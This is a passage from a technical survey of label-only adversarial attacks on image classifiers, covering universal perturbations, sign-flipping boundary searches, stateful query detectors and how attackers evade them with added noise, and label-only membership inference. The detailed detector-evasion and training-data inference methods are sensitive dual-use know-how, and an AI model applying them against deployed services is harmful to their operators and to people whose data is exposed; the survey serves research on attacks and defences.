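Decision-BADGE outperformed the white-box baseline, a universal attack based on DeepFool, but this is weak evidence about how much access to a network's internals helps an attacker. A white-box attacker can also count the network's predicted labels, so they can always do at least as well as Decision-BADGE by running it. The result shows only that the baseline was far from the best white-box attack. The same argument applies to SimBA, since an attacker who treats each image separately could add the universal perturbation to all of them. In Wu and colleagues' tests, SimBA fooled VGG16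 on 98.44 percent of CIFAR-10 images.

Yu and colleagues also report that Decision-BADGE made fewer updates than SimBA on ViT-T, 156,000 against 23.3 million. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a Decision-BADGE update uses 256 images and a SimBA update uses one. If SimBA makes one or two queries per update, it made between 23 and 47 million queries, fewer than Decision-BADGE's 80 million.

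### Targeted attacks and stuck searches

Yu and colleagues ran the targeted version of their attack for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes on five convolutional networks. Averaged over the classes, between 70.03 and 88.90 percent of the images got the target label, depending on the network.

Four of the 50 attacks failed completely. They ended with 9.73 to 10.03 percent of images in the target class, and a tenth of the test images belong to each class anyway. The searches seem more likely to have stalled than to have failed because some classes have robust features, as Yu and colleagues suggest, since none of these target classes failed on every network. For example, the attack targeting "ship" failed on ResNet20 at 10.03 percent but reached 98.34 percent on VGG19.

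That last figure also shows a weakness in the untargeted attack. If 98.34 percent of images get the label "ship" and only 10 percent are ships, the perturbation fools the network on at least 88 percent of images. Yet the untargeted attack did badly on VGG19, with a success rate of 45.54 percent in the first version of the paper. It missed a much better perturbation within the same limit. A natural explanation is that it got stuck in a local minimum of the batch accuracy loss.

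The attack needs a much larger limit on MNIST digits. In the first version of the paper, the attack fooled 0.79 percent of images with the usual limit of 10 brightness steps and 80.95 percent with a limit of 99. With the usual limit, the count is probably almost as flat as in the earlier example of black-and-white digits.

### Universal patches with 50,000 queries

An attacker can use far fewer queries if allowed to replace part of the image. *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a single 7 × 7 patch that makes a classifier assign images of one class to another chosen class. The patch covers 4.79 percent of a CIFAR-10 image, and its pixels can take any value. The attacker has 100 images and 50,000 queries, enough to try only 500 patches on all 100 images.

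The HardBeat attack first searches for a good position and starting pattern for the patch. It then adds random noise to the patch and records the label for each image and each noise pattern. From these labels it computes a direction for each image, much as HopSkipJumpAttack does, and then averages the directions. The average gives more weight to images on which the current noise produces the target label more often than before, and less to images that always get the target label. The attacker also sometimes returns to one of the four best earlier patches, or to a mixture of an earlier patch and a similar one.

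Unlike a batch count, HardBeat keeps track of which images changed their labels. In one example, changing cat labels to dog labels, its weighting raised the success rate from 20.9 to 80.1 percent.

Tao and colleagues compared several attacks on ResNet18 across all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. HardBeat found a patch with a success rate above 50 percent for 25 pairs, compared with 7 for an adapted HopSkipJumpAttack and 5 for a version of SPSA adapted to use labels. HardBeat's advantage over SPSA could come from several things, including its starting patch and its memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the batch loss.

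They also varied the number of images, apparently with the same budget of 50,000 queries, which comes closest to the comparison missing from the Decision-BADGE experiments. These are the numbers of pairs with a success rate above 50 percent:

| Images | HopSkipJumpAttack | HardBeat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 30 | 9 | 19 |
| 50 | 9 | 22 |
| 100 | 7 | 25 |

Using more images clearly helped HardBeat but made little difference to HopSkipJumpAttack. However, a patch built from 100 images should work better on new images than one built from 10, even if the attacker measures every slope perfectly. The experiment therefore combines two effects, less noise per step and better generalization. Decision-BADGE draws batches of every size from the same 50,000 images, so its batch size mainly affects the noise.

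HardBeat was also tested on image classifiers that Tao and colleagues trained with two commercial services, Azure and Clarifai. Its success rate averaged 74 percent on ten class pairs per service, with ten images and 240 queries for each patch. The adapted HopSkipJumpAttack averaged 60 and 53 percent with the same number of images and queries, so many of these pairs were probably easy. None of these rates are comparable with Decision-BADGE's, because that attack changes every pixel slightly and has to fool the classifier on images of all classes.

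### The missing test at equal queries

A search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no independent replication of Decision-BADGE and no newer universal perturbation attack that uses only labels. Recent papers on universal perturbations use more information or rely on transfer, as *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* does. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, on the grounds that the indicator of misclassification "is not amenable to optimization". That is true for a single image, but the batch results show that the indicator's average over many images can be optimized. Among label-only attacks, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* still treats one image at a time.

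*An Enhanced Zeroth-Order Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Framework for Constrained Finite-Sum Optimization* (2025) uses scores, but it plots the success of universal perturbations against the number of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Decision-BADGE needs the same kind of plot. An evaluator could give every run the same budget, say 10 million queries, and compare batches of 1, 8, 32 and 256 images drawn from the same training set. Each batch size would need its own tuned step size and several random seeds, and the evaluator should report the success rate on new images at regular intervals, not just at the end. Repeating the runs with cross-entropy on true scores would show how many more queries the attack needs when it has only labels. Swapping DUAttack's diagonal steps with Decision-BADGE's random ones would separate the effect of the step pattern from that of the loss.

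In the earlier example of a noisy batch, the number of queries needed with small steps is proportional to $n + 299$, where $n$ is the number of images per update. Batches of 256 should therefore need about 1.85 times as many queries as single images, and batches of 32 only about 10 percent more. If an experiment found that batches of 256 did better than single images with the same number of queries, the cause would have to be something this calculation leaves out, such as the longer steps that a reliable count allows.

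## 2020 to 2026: coarser searches, fewer queries and query monitoring

Decision-BADGE used about 80 million queries to build one universal perturbation. Meanwhile, researchers who attack one image at a time have reduced the number of queries needed for an easy untargeted attack to a few hundred, mainly by searching a smaller set of directions and measuring less along each one.

### Flipping blocks of signs

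RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) minimizes the distance $g$ to the boundary under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. It searches only directions whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. Chen and Gu chose these directions because strong white-box attacks under this norm mostly end at a corner of the allowed region, where every value has changed by the maximum.

A CIFAR-10 image still has $2^{3072}$ such patterns, so the attacker searches them in blocks:

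1. The attacker starts with a pattern of plus signs and measures the distance to the boundary along it.
2. The attacker flips all the signs in one half of the pattern and applies Sign-OPT's one-query test at the old distance. If the label stays the same, the attacker drops the flip.
3. If the label changes, the attacker finds the new, shorter distance by binary search and keeps the flip.
4. After both halves come quarters, eighths and so on, down to single values.

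Sign-OPT adds up 200 such answers before it moves, whereas RayS acts on each one at once and has no step size to tune.

Suppose a classifier with four inputs has the margin $5x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_3 - x_4 - 10$ and is attacked from the origin. If each input changes by a distance $r$, with signs given by the pattern $d$, the margin becomes $r\,(w \cdot d) - 10$, where $w = (5, 2, -2, -1)$. The distance to the boundary is therefore $10/(w \cdot d)$ if $w \cdot d$ is positive.

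| Pattern tried | $w \cdot d$ | Margin at the old distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +, +) | 4 | – | start, distance 2.5 |
| (−, −, +, +) | −10 | −35 | drop |
| (+, +, −, −) | 10 | 15 | keep, distance 1 |
| (−, +, −, −) | 0 | −10 | drop |
| (+, −, −, −) | 6 | −4 | drop |
| (+, +, +, −) | 6 | −4 | drop |
| (+, +, −, +) | 8 | −2 | drop |

The attacker finds the best possible pattern, which has the same signs as the weights, after six checks and two binary searches. Blocks help here because neighboring inputs need to change in the same direction, as neighboring pixels often do. If the weights were $(5, -2, 2, -1)$, flipping either half would give a worse pattern, and the attacker would make no progress until the blocks had shrunk to single inputs.

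For a linear classifier, making single flips always leads to the best pattern. For other classifiers, Chen and Gu prove only that the simple version of the attack, given enough queries, stops at a pattern where no single flip brings the boundary closer.

RayS fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8 percent of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. It needed 574 queries on average. Under the same limits, Sign-OPT succeeded on 36.0 percent of the images and HopSkipJumpAttack on 19.9 percent. Part of this gap comes from the norm, since the older attacks were mainly built to minimize $\ell_2$ distance. On a small CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 0.031, HopSkipJumpAttack did almost as well as RayS. It succeeded on 99.7 percent of the images with 1,022 queries, while RayS succeeded on 99.8 percent with 793.

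RayS also turned out to be a good test for gradient masking. Chen and Gu gave it 40,000 queries per image on five CIFAR-10 networks whose designers had trained them to resist attack. The table gives the accuracy that remained, next to the result of the best white-box attack they ran:

| Training method | Best white-box attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 55.3% | 57.3% |
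| Sensible adversarial training | 57.9% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.9% | 46.9% |

RayS did better than the white-box attacks on the last three networks, which is a common warning sign that white-box tests have overestimated a network's robustness. All three had seemed more robust than a network trained with plain adversarial training, but they were less robust than that network against RayS.

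### Comparing two directions without measuring either

RayS still runs a binary search for every flip it keeps. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) removed most of these searches. The attacker flips two neighboring blocks separately and queries both new directions at the same distance. If only one of them changes the label, that direction is better, and the attacker keeps it without measuring how much better. If both change the label, the attacker tries a shorter distance and keeps adjusting it until only one does.

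Wang and colleagues estimate the number of queries by assuming that the two directions' boundary distances are independent draws from one distribution. Each direction changes the label with probability 1/2 when tested at the median distance, so the two labels differ half of the time. The attacker therefore needs two rounds of two queries on average, or four queries in total, compared with about ten for a binary search to within 0.001. The ADBA-md version estimates the median from a curve fitted to measured distances.

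The independence assumption is doubtful because both directions are copies of the same pattern with one block changed. In the experiments, ADBA-md used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the figure of four, but the average includes every round in which both flips failed at the first distance, and those rounds end after two queries.

Skipping the measurement can make the attacker leave the best pattern for a worse one, as the four-input example shows. At the starting distance of 2.5, only the flip to (+, +, −, −) changes the label. The attacker accepts it after two queries but keeps 2.5 as the recorded distance, although the true distance is now 1. Next the attacker compares flips of the first and second inputs at 2.5. Flipping the second input works, with a margin of 5, so the attacker moves from the best pattern to (+, −, −, −), whose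 true distance is 1.67. Wang and colleagues knew that their method doesn't compare new directions with the true distance of the current one. In their preliminary tests, doing so doubled the number of queries and hardly improved the result.

Overall, the trade reduced the number of queries. With the same limit and budget as in the RayS experiments, ADBA-md needed 37 to 58 percent fewer queries than RayS on six ImageNet networks, and both succeeded on nearly all images. On ResNet-50, ADBA-md averaged 686 queries and RayS averaged 1,244. Chen and Gu had reported an average of 574 for RayS on a network of the same name, so the two papers' numbers can't be compared directly.

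### Sign patterns and the gradient

For a linear classifier, the best pattern consists of the signs of the weights. For a network, the nearest equivalent is the sign of the gradient at each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, a simple white-box attack, uses these signs directly. In January 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* set out to prove that flipping signs approximates this pattern.

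Its first theorem concerns patterns drawn at random. To find one whose cosine with the gradient is at least $\zeta$, except with probability $\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$m \geq \ln(1/\delta)\; e^{C d \zeta^2}$$

patterns, where $d$ is the number of input values and $C \geq 1$ is a constant. With $C = 1$, a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image and an even chance of success, this comes to 15 trillion. The bound is loose. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, the cosine of a random pattern is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072} = 0.018$, and about 47 million draws would do. Neither number describes RayS, which doesn't draw its patterns independently but improves one pattern step by step.

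The second theorem does cover the block search. Let $\nabla$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss and $G$ an upper limit on the size of its components. The agreement between the final pattern $\hat d$ and the gradient's signs is then at least

$$\operatorname{sign}(\nabla)^\top \hat d \;\geq\; \frac{\|\nabla\|_1}{G}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_l \eta_l}{\|\nabla\|_1}\right).$$

The error $\eta_l$ measures how far the total absolute gradient of the block chosen in round $l$ falls below that of the block with the largest total. This standard is odd because it can count a correct choice as an error. In the four-input example, the first half has a total weight of 7 and the second a total of 3, but RayS is right to flip the second half because the signs in the first are already correct. The theorem counts this choice as an error of 4 out of 10. Once the errors add up to $\|\nabla\|_1$, the theorem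 no longer guarantees anything. It helps explain why flipping blocks can recover gradient signs, but it doesn't predict how many queries an attack will need.

The same paper introduces an attack, DPAttack, with two changes to the search. The starting pattern copies the frequency statistics of the image under attack, without using any queries, and the blocks follow runs of equal signs in that pattern instead of fixed halves and quarters. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55.0 percent of 200 images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5 percent for ADBA and 16.5 percent for RayS. With 5,000 queries, all three reached 100 percent.

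In an experiment on a vision transformer with 500 queries, the advantage came from combining the new starting pattern with the new blocks, which succeeded on 85.5 percent of images. ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5 percent, whether it started from plus signs or from the new pattern. The new blocks also succeeded on 75.5 percent when the start was all plus signs, which contains no runs to follow. Neither the pattern nor the blocks use another network, though the pattern relies on an assumption about which frequencies networks are sensitive to.

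### Trial directions on a flat boundary

Restricting the search to sign patterns is harder under the $\ell_2$ norm. HopSkipJumpAttack uses most of its queries to estimate a slope, and the image gets no closer to the original during those queries. In 2021, *SurFree*, by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, proposed using no queries to estimate the slope and trying more directions instead.

Suppose the attacker has a boundary point at distance $D$ from the original image. The attacker picks a random direction perpendicular to the line between the two and treats the boundary as a straight line in the plane containing both that line and the new direction. The trial points lie at distance $D\cos\theta$ from the original, where $\theta$ is the angle turned toward the new direction. If the perpendicular from the original to the boundary line is at angle $\psi$, every trial point at an angle between 0 and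 $\psi$ has the desired label, and the one at $\psi$ is the closest boundary point in the plane. So the attacker tries a few angles on both sides of zero, starting with the largest, and refines the first success by binary search.

In the two-input toy classifier with margin $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$, the attacker might start at (3.33, 0). Turning by 30 degrees leads to (2.5, 1.44), where the margin is 3.3 and the distance has fallen from 3.33 to 2.89. The best angle is 53.1 degrees, which gives (1.2, 1.6), the nearest boundary point.

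If the boundary is flat everywhere, working through a full set of perpendicular directions leads to the closest point on it. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,527 such directions, and a random one usually lets the attack turn only slightly. SurFree therefore draws its directions from low-frequency patterns shaped like the image's content.

Xu and colleagues later compared SurFree with the older attacks on Inception-v4, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. After 2,000 queries in untargeted attacks, SurFree's mean $\ell_2$ distance was 38.48, against 44.53 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 48.23 for Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries the order had reversed, with SurFree at 13.82, HopSkipJumpAttack at 11.65 and Sign-OPT at 8.79. Estimating the slope, as HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT do, is a poor use of the first queries but helps later.

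### Momentum, coarse patterns and substitute networks

Xu and colleagues kept Sign-OPT's objective and changed how the attacker uses the estimated slopes. Their attack, ARS-OPT, tracks the current direction $\theta$ and a second vector $m$ that accumulates earlier steps. In each round the attacker estimates the gradient of $g$ at a point between them,

$$\tilde\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\, m,$$

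and then updates both vectors.

The two updates need estimates of different sizes. From $q$ perpendicular directions, the attacker forms the signed sum $v$ as in Sign-OPT, then measures the actual slope of $g$ along $v$. On average, this recovers the gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q - 1) + 1\right),$$

which is 0.042 for a CIFAR-10 image and 200 directions. The attacker uses this small estimate to update $\theta$. To update $m$, the attacker divides by the factor, which makes the estimate 24 times as long and correct on average, but also magnifies its noise. The $1/T^2$ bound that Xu and colleagues prove for $T$ rounds applies to an idealized version of the algorithm with a smooth, convex $g$. Their corresponding bound for Sign-OPT is $(\ln T)/T$.

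PARS-OPT adds outside knowledge from substitute networks, also called surrogates, in the same way as the earlier attack by Ma and colleagues. That attack, Prior-OPT, has no momentum, so the experiments make it possible to tell the two effects apart. These are mean $\ell_2$ distances, comparable within each column:

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
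|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT (momentum) | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| Prior-OPT (two surrogates) | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT (momentum, two surrogates) | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT-S (momentum, coarse patterns) | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |

In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, momentum alone did slightly worse than plain Sign-OPT, and nearly all of PARS-OPT's gain came from the surrogates. In targeted attacks, momentum reduced the distance, by almost two-thirds on the transformer Swin, and the surrogates added hardly anything.

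The most interesting row is arguably ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogates but draws its random directions from patterns of 56 × 56 pixels instead of full-size ones. For Inception-v4, this reduces 268,203 dimensions to 9,408, and the number of labels needed for a given accuracy within that smaller space falls in proportion. Although the coarse patterns rule out some perturbations, the attack had the smallest distances in both targeted columns and came within 0.9 of the best in the untargeted ones. Assuming that useful perturbations are smooth therefore gives much of the benefit that surrogates provide in untargeted attacks.

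### Reference images for targeted attacks

RayS first searches along a direction made up entirely of plus signs, which works when any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, a ray in that direction may never reach the desired class. Yuan and colleagues found that targeted RayS attacks failed on all 1,000 ImageNet photographs within 5,000 queries, even when each pixel value could change by up to 0.2, or 51 brightness steps.

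GuidedRay, an attack published in September 2026, starts from a reference image of the target class. The attacker subtracts the original image from it and uses only the signs of the differences as the direction of a ray. Without the sizes, the ray can miss the target class, so the attacker queries one point on it. If the label is wrong, the attacker rotates, crops or recolors the reference, or adds noise to it, and tries again. Once a ray works, the attacker switches to RayS's block flips.

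Yuan and colleagues compared success rates after 5,000 queries on ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.03, and on DenseNet-121 for ImageNet, with a limit of 0.2:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| RayS (no reference) | 38.9% | 0% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 51.8% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 29.0% |
| GuidedRay, one reference | 81.0% | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay, ten references | 91.1% | 71.4% |

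HopSkipJumpAttack and Bounce, another recent boundary attack, received the same single reference as GuidedRay, so GuidedRay's lead in the fourth row comes from using the reference better. The last row reflects more outside knowledge. In a third comparison, on CIFAR-100, RayS used the reference as its starting direction but did not make the repeated trials. It improved only modestly and stayed far behind GuidedRay, so most of the gain there came from trying many varied directions. Replacing the block flips with random ones lowered the CIFAR-10 rate from 81.0 to 69.5 percent, so the second stage matters too. In untargeted attacks, where a reference helps little, GuidedRay and RayS were almost equal on ImageNet, at 93.9 and 93.4 percent with a limit of 0.03.

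Yuan and colleagues found that 10.1 percent of rays from an ImageNet reference reached the target class when they scanned 200 distances along each ray, but 47.2 percent did when they queried a single distance. A full scan should find at least about as many such rays as a single query, so the two tests must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

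All these attacks send the classifier many versions of one image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed using this pattern to detect them. The defender keeps a record of past queries and looks for signs that someone is building an adversarial example, instead of judging each input separately.

Boundary search is especially exposed to query monitoring because many of its queries are nearly identical. Each step of a binary search halves the difference between successive queries, and HopSkipJumpAttack then queries a hundred or more nearly identical images around one boundary point. RayS changes a single block at a time, so late in the attack almost all of the image stays the same from one query to the next. Blacklight, a defense from 2022, rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short segments and stores a fingerprint of each. It flags a query that shares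 too many fingerprints with an earlier one.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested Blacklight on a vision transformer with at most 100 queries per image. Blacklight detected every run of HopSkipJumpAttack, RayS and ADBA, after an average of nine, five and two queries respectively. It detected about 77 percent of DPAttack's runs, but none after the attacker added random noise to the queries. With the noise, DPAttack still succeeded on 41 to 43 percent of the images.

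*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of such detectors. First, an attacker can learn how much noise makes queries look different, so the defense rounds pixel values with secret randomness, and more coarsely than Blacklight. Second, harmless images can be alike, such as successive frames from a security camera. So after finding a run of at least 15 similar queries, the defender checks the classifier's internal probabilities for the class of the first image. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, and these probabilities tend to be correlated over time. The defender can use them even if the service returns only labels.

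Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with ordinary images and camera frames. They averaged the results over five attacks, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack:

| Defense | CIFAR-10, attacks detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attacks detected | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
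| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Detection took 20 queries on average on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. A false alarm rate of 6 percent would still be a burden on a large service. If one query in a thousand belonged to an attack, about 98 percent of flagged queries would be harmless. But the test set contained an unusually large share of camera frames, so the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic could be lower.

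The main objection to stateful defenses is that attackers adapt. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced OARS, which probes the detector and then adjusts an existing attack to it. In Lee and colleagues' tests on 20 ImageNet images, OARS got past Blacklight in 35 percent of runs with HopSkipJumpAttack and 55 percent with the Boundary Attack. It never succeeded against the new defense's similarity check within 50,000 queries. Lee and colleagues did not test the noisy version of DPAttack. Fast attacks may also be a problem. On an undefended ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5 percent of ImageNet photographs within 20 queries, and the new defense needed more than 20 queries on average to detect an attack.

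*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures. A detector set to raise few false alarms must miss some attacks, and how many it misses depends on the similarity measure and on how similar ordinary queries are to each other. Detection also does not stop adversarial examples built on a substitute network, so the 2019 paper proposes combining it with defenses against transfer.

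None of these evaluations includes a batch attack. All five attacks in Lee and colleagues' tests work on one image at a time, as do those in the Blacklight comparison. Decision-BADGE queries each of its 50,000 training images about 1,600 times, which gives a detector many similar queries to match, but they arrive two at a time, with about 100,000 other queries before the same image returns. Detection would depend on how long the detector keeps its records, so the result is hard to predict and an evaluator would have to measure it directly.

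## 2020 to 2026: what labels reveal about scores, training data and parameters

An attacker who sees only a classifier's labels can make it err without learning how confident it is. With two classes, logits of (2, 0) give the first class a probability of 88.1 percent and logits of (6, 0) give it 99.8 percent, but the label is the same. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, note that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number or adding the same function of the input to each leaves every label unchanged. The multiplication changes the probabilities, but the addition does not.

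The multiplier can also differ between inputs, as long as it is always positive. Suppose one image has logits (2, 0) and another has (6, 0). Multiplying the first pair by 6 and leaving the second alone gives (12, 0) and (6, 0). The first image now has the higher confidence, although neither label has changed. Without further knowledge of the classifier, labels don't even determine which of two images has the higher confidence.

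### Quantities that labels determine

Tripling the margin of the toy classifier, from $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$ to $9x_1 + 12x_2 - 30$, separates what an attacker can recover from what stays hidden:

| Quantity | Original margin | Tripled margin |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the origin to the boundary along (1, 0) | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Direction of the boundary's normal | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Share of noisy copies of the origin that get the desired label | 2.28% | 2.28% |
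| Batch accuracy at $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ | 50% | 50% |
| Length of the margin's gradient | 5 | 15 |
| Probability of the desired class at the origin | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ |

Binary search, HopSkipJumpAttack, noise averaging and batch counts estimate the quantities in the first four rows. With enough queries, an attacker can measure each of these as accurately as needed, but no number of queries gives the last two. The slope of the batch accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the scores either. Tripling the margins makes every gradient three times as long but leaves only a third as many images with margins within a given distance of zero, and these effects cancel.

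The table also shows that the averaged score of Ilyas and colleagues can be far from the softmax probability it replaces. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the desired label appears 2.28 percent of the time at the origin, about 500 times its softmax probability of 0.0045 percent. Both numbers rise as the input approaches the boundary, so an attack can still use the score in place of the probability.

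### A rate over images

Yu and colleagues say Decision-BADGE uses the labels in a batch to "reconstruct probability distribution" information that a single label loses. The attack measures batch accuracy, which is the fraction of images classified correctly, rather than the scores for any one image.

Two binary classifiers can have the same batch accuracy but very different scores. Suppose both classify 80 images correctly in a batch of 100. One gives its chosen class a probability of 0.51 on every image, and the other gives it 0.99. The average probability of the correct class is then $0.8 \times 0.51 + 0.2 \times 0.49 = 0.506$ for the first classifier and 0.794 for the second.

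The two kinds of probability agree on average when the classifier is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 80 percent of the images to which it assigns 80 percent confidence, and likewise at every other level. Its accuracy on a large batch of ordinary images then equals its average confidence. But the attacker still doesn't learn which images have high confidence, and a classifier calibrated on ordinary images may not be calibrated on perturbed ones.

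### Sampled labels and score offsets

Some classifiers draw their label at random according to their output probabilities. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that an attacker can then recover the probabilities for an input with arbitrary precision by querying it repeatedly and counting how often each label appears.

The number of queries depends on how confident the classifier is. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of one of them. After $n$ queries, the standard error of the estimated logit difference is about

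$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

Reducing this error to 0.1 takes about 950 queries if the true difference is 2, about 40,500 if it is 6 and 2.2 million if it is 10. At a difference of 10, the less likely label appears about once in 22,000 queries, so the attacker needs a great many queries to estimate its frequency.

Repeated queries of the same input estimate how often the service returns each label, which may differ from the network's own scores. Suppose a two-class service swaps the network's top label for the other one 5 percent of the time. Every input then gives a split of about 95 to 5, whether the network was nearly undecided or almost certain, so the counts measure only the swap rate.

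An attacker can learn much more from labels if the interface lets them add a known offset to a class's score. Suppose the logits are (2, 0) and the attacker adds $b$ to the second one. The label changes when $b$ passes 2, so a binary search over $b$ finds the logit difference, and softmax converts it to a probability of 88.1 percent for the first class. If the classifier is deterministic, searching between 0 and 16 to within 0.001 takes 14 queries. A more confident classifier, with logits of (6, 0), takes the same number of queries. With ten classes, the attacker repeats the search for each of the top class's nine rivals. If all the differences are below 16, about 126 queries give every logit difference and therefore every probability. Changing the image can't replace the offset, because the attacker doesn't know how much the change adds to each score.

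### Which examples a classifier trained on

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in a classifier's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If the training data came only from cancer patients, learning that a person's record was in it reveals that the person has cancer.

The usual attack reads the confidence score, because classifiers tend to be more confident on the examples they have trained on. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, carried it out without scores. Their point of comparison was a very simple attack that queries the candidate example once and guesses "member" if the label is correct. If half of the candidates are members, and the classifier's accuracy is $a_{\text{train}}$ on its training data and $a_{\text{test}}$ on new data, the share of correct guesses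 is

$$\tfrac12\, a_{\text{train}} + \tfrac12\,(1 - a_{\text{test}}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}).$$

With accuracies of 100 and 70 percent, the attacker guesses correctly 65 percent of the time.

To do better, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used the distance to the decision boundary as a stand-in for confidence. For a linear classifier with two classes, that distance is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$, as in the toy problem. The numerator is the logit difference, which determines the confidence. The attacker doesn't know $\|w\|_2$, but it is the same for every input, so sorting the inputs by distance also sorts them by confidence. A membership attack needs only this order and a threshold. For deep networks, the two orders can differ, as the example with the varying multiplier showed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected them to match well enough because networks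 are often close to linear near the data.

They measured an example's stability in three ways:

- HopSkipJumpAttack finds a small perturbation that changes the label, and the attacker guesses "member" if its $\ell_2$ norm exceeds a threshold. Examples with a wrong label count as having distance zero.
- The attacker adds random noise to the example many times and counts how often the label stays correct.
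- The attacker rotates or shifts the image slightly and records which versions the classifier gets wrong. Shifts by a total of $d$ pixels take $4d + 1$ queries, including one for the original, so one-pixel shifts take only five.

The attacker sets the threshold using a shadow model, a classifier they trained on similar data, because they know which examples it was trained on. For the rotations and shifts, they use the shadow model to train a second, small classifier that predicts membership from the recorded errors.

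On CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on 100 to 10,000 images, an attack using the boundary distance did at least as well as one that reads all the confidence scores. Attacks using rotations and shifts did worse than the score-based attack but consistently better than the simple attack, and combining them with the boundary distance gave the best results. On non-image data, an attack using random noise and 10,000 queries came within 4 percentage points of the score-based attack. Label stability under noise can therefore be a good practical substitute for confidence, though their values differ.

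The results also undermined defenses that change the confidence scores but not the labels. MemGuard, which adds noise to the scores, protected against attacks that use them but hardly affected attacks that use labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this approach confidence masking, by analogy with gradient masking. The only defenses that clearly helped were strong $\ell_2$ regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, and differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example.

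These classifiers had small training sets and overfitted heavily, as was usual in such tests. All the attacks weakened as the training set grew, because the gap between training and test accuracy shrank.

Li and Zhang developed a boundary-distance attack at about the same time, along with a transfer attack that takes the membership signal from a substitute model. According to *OSLO* (2024), short for one-shot label-only, the boundary attacks were still the state of the art among label-only methods. But earlier label-only attacks typically needed many queries and found few members when false alarms had to be rare.

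Average accuracy understates that weakness. When a model has 100 percent training accuracy and 70 percent test accuracy, the simple attack flags every member but also 70 percent of non-members. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, only 1.4 percent of the flagged examples are members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues reported accuracy on sets in which half of the examples were members, so false alarms made up a much smaller share of the flagged examples.

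### Gradient estimates and natural images

Membership inference concerns individual examples, but Garcia, Chen and colleagues argued in *Less is More* (2023) that label-only attacks also pick up information about the training data as a whole. The data manifold is the tiny, connected part of all possible pixel combinations that natural images fill. An adversarial example on the manifold looks like a picture that could occur naturally, whereas ordinary noise moves an image off it.

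Their argument treats an attack as a chain. The data manifold $M$ influences the classifier's gradients $G$, and the attacker uses labels to form estimates $\tilde G$ of those gradients. If the estimates depend on the manifold only through the true gradients, the data processing inequality from information theory gives

$$I(M; \tilde G) \leq I(M; G),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Garcia and colleagues proposed that the right side rises when an attack works with fewer dimensions, for instance by searching over coarse patterns instead of single pixels.

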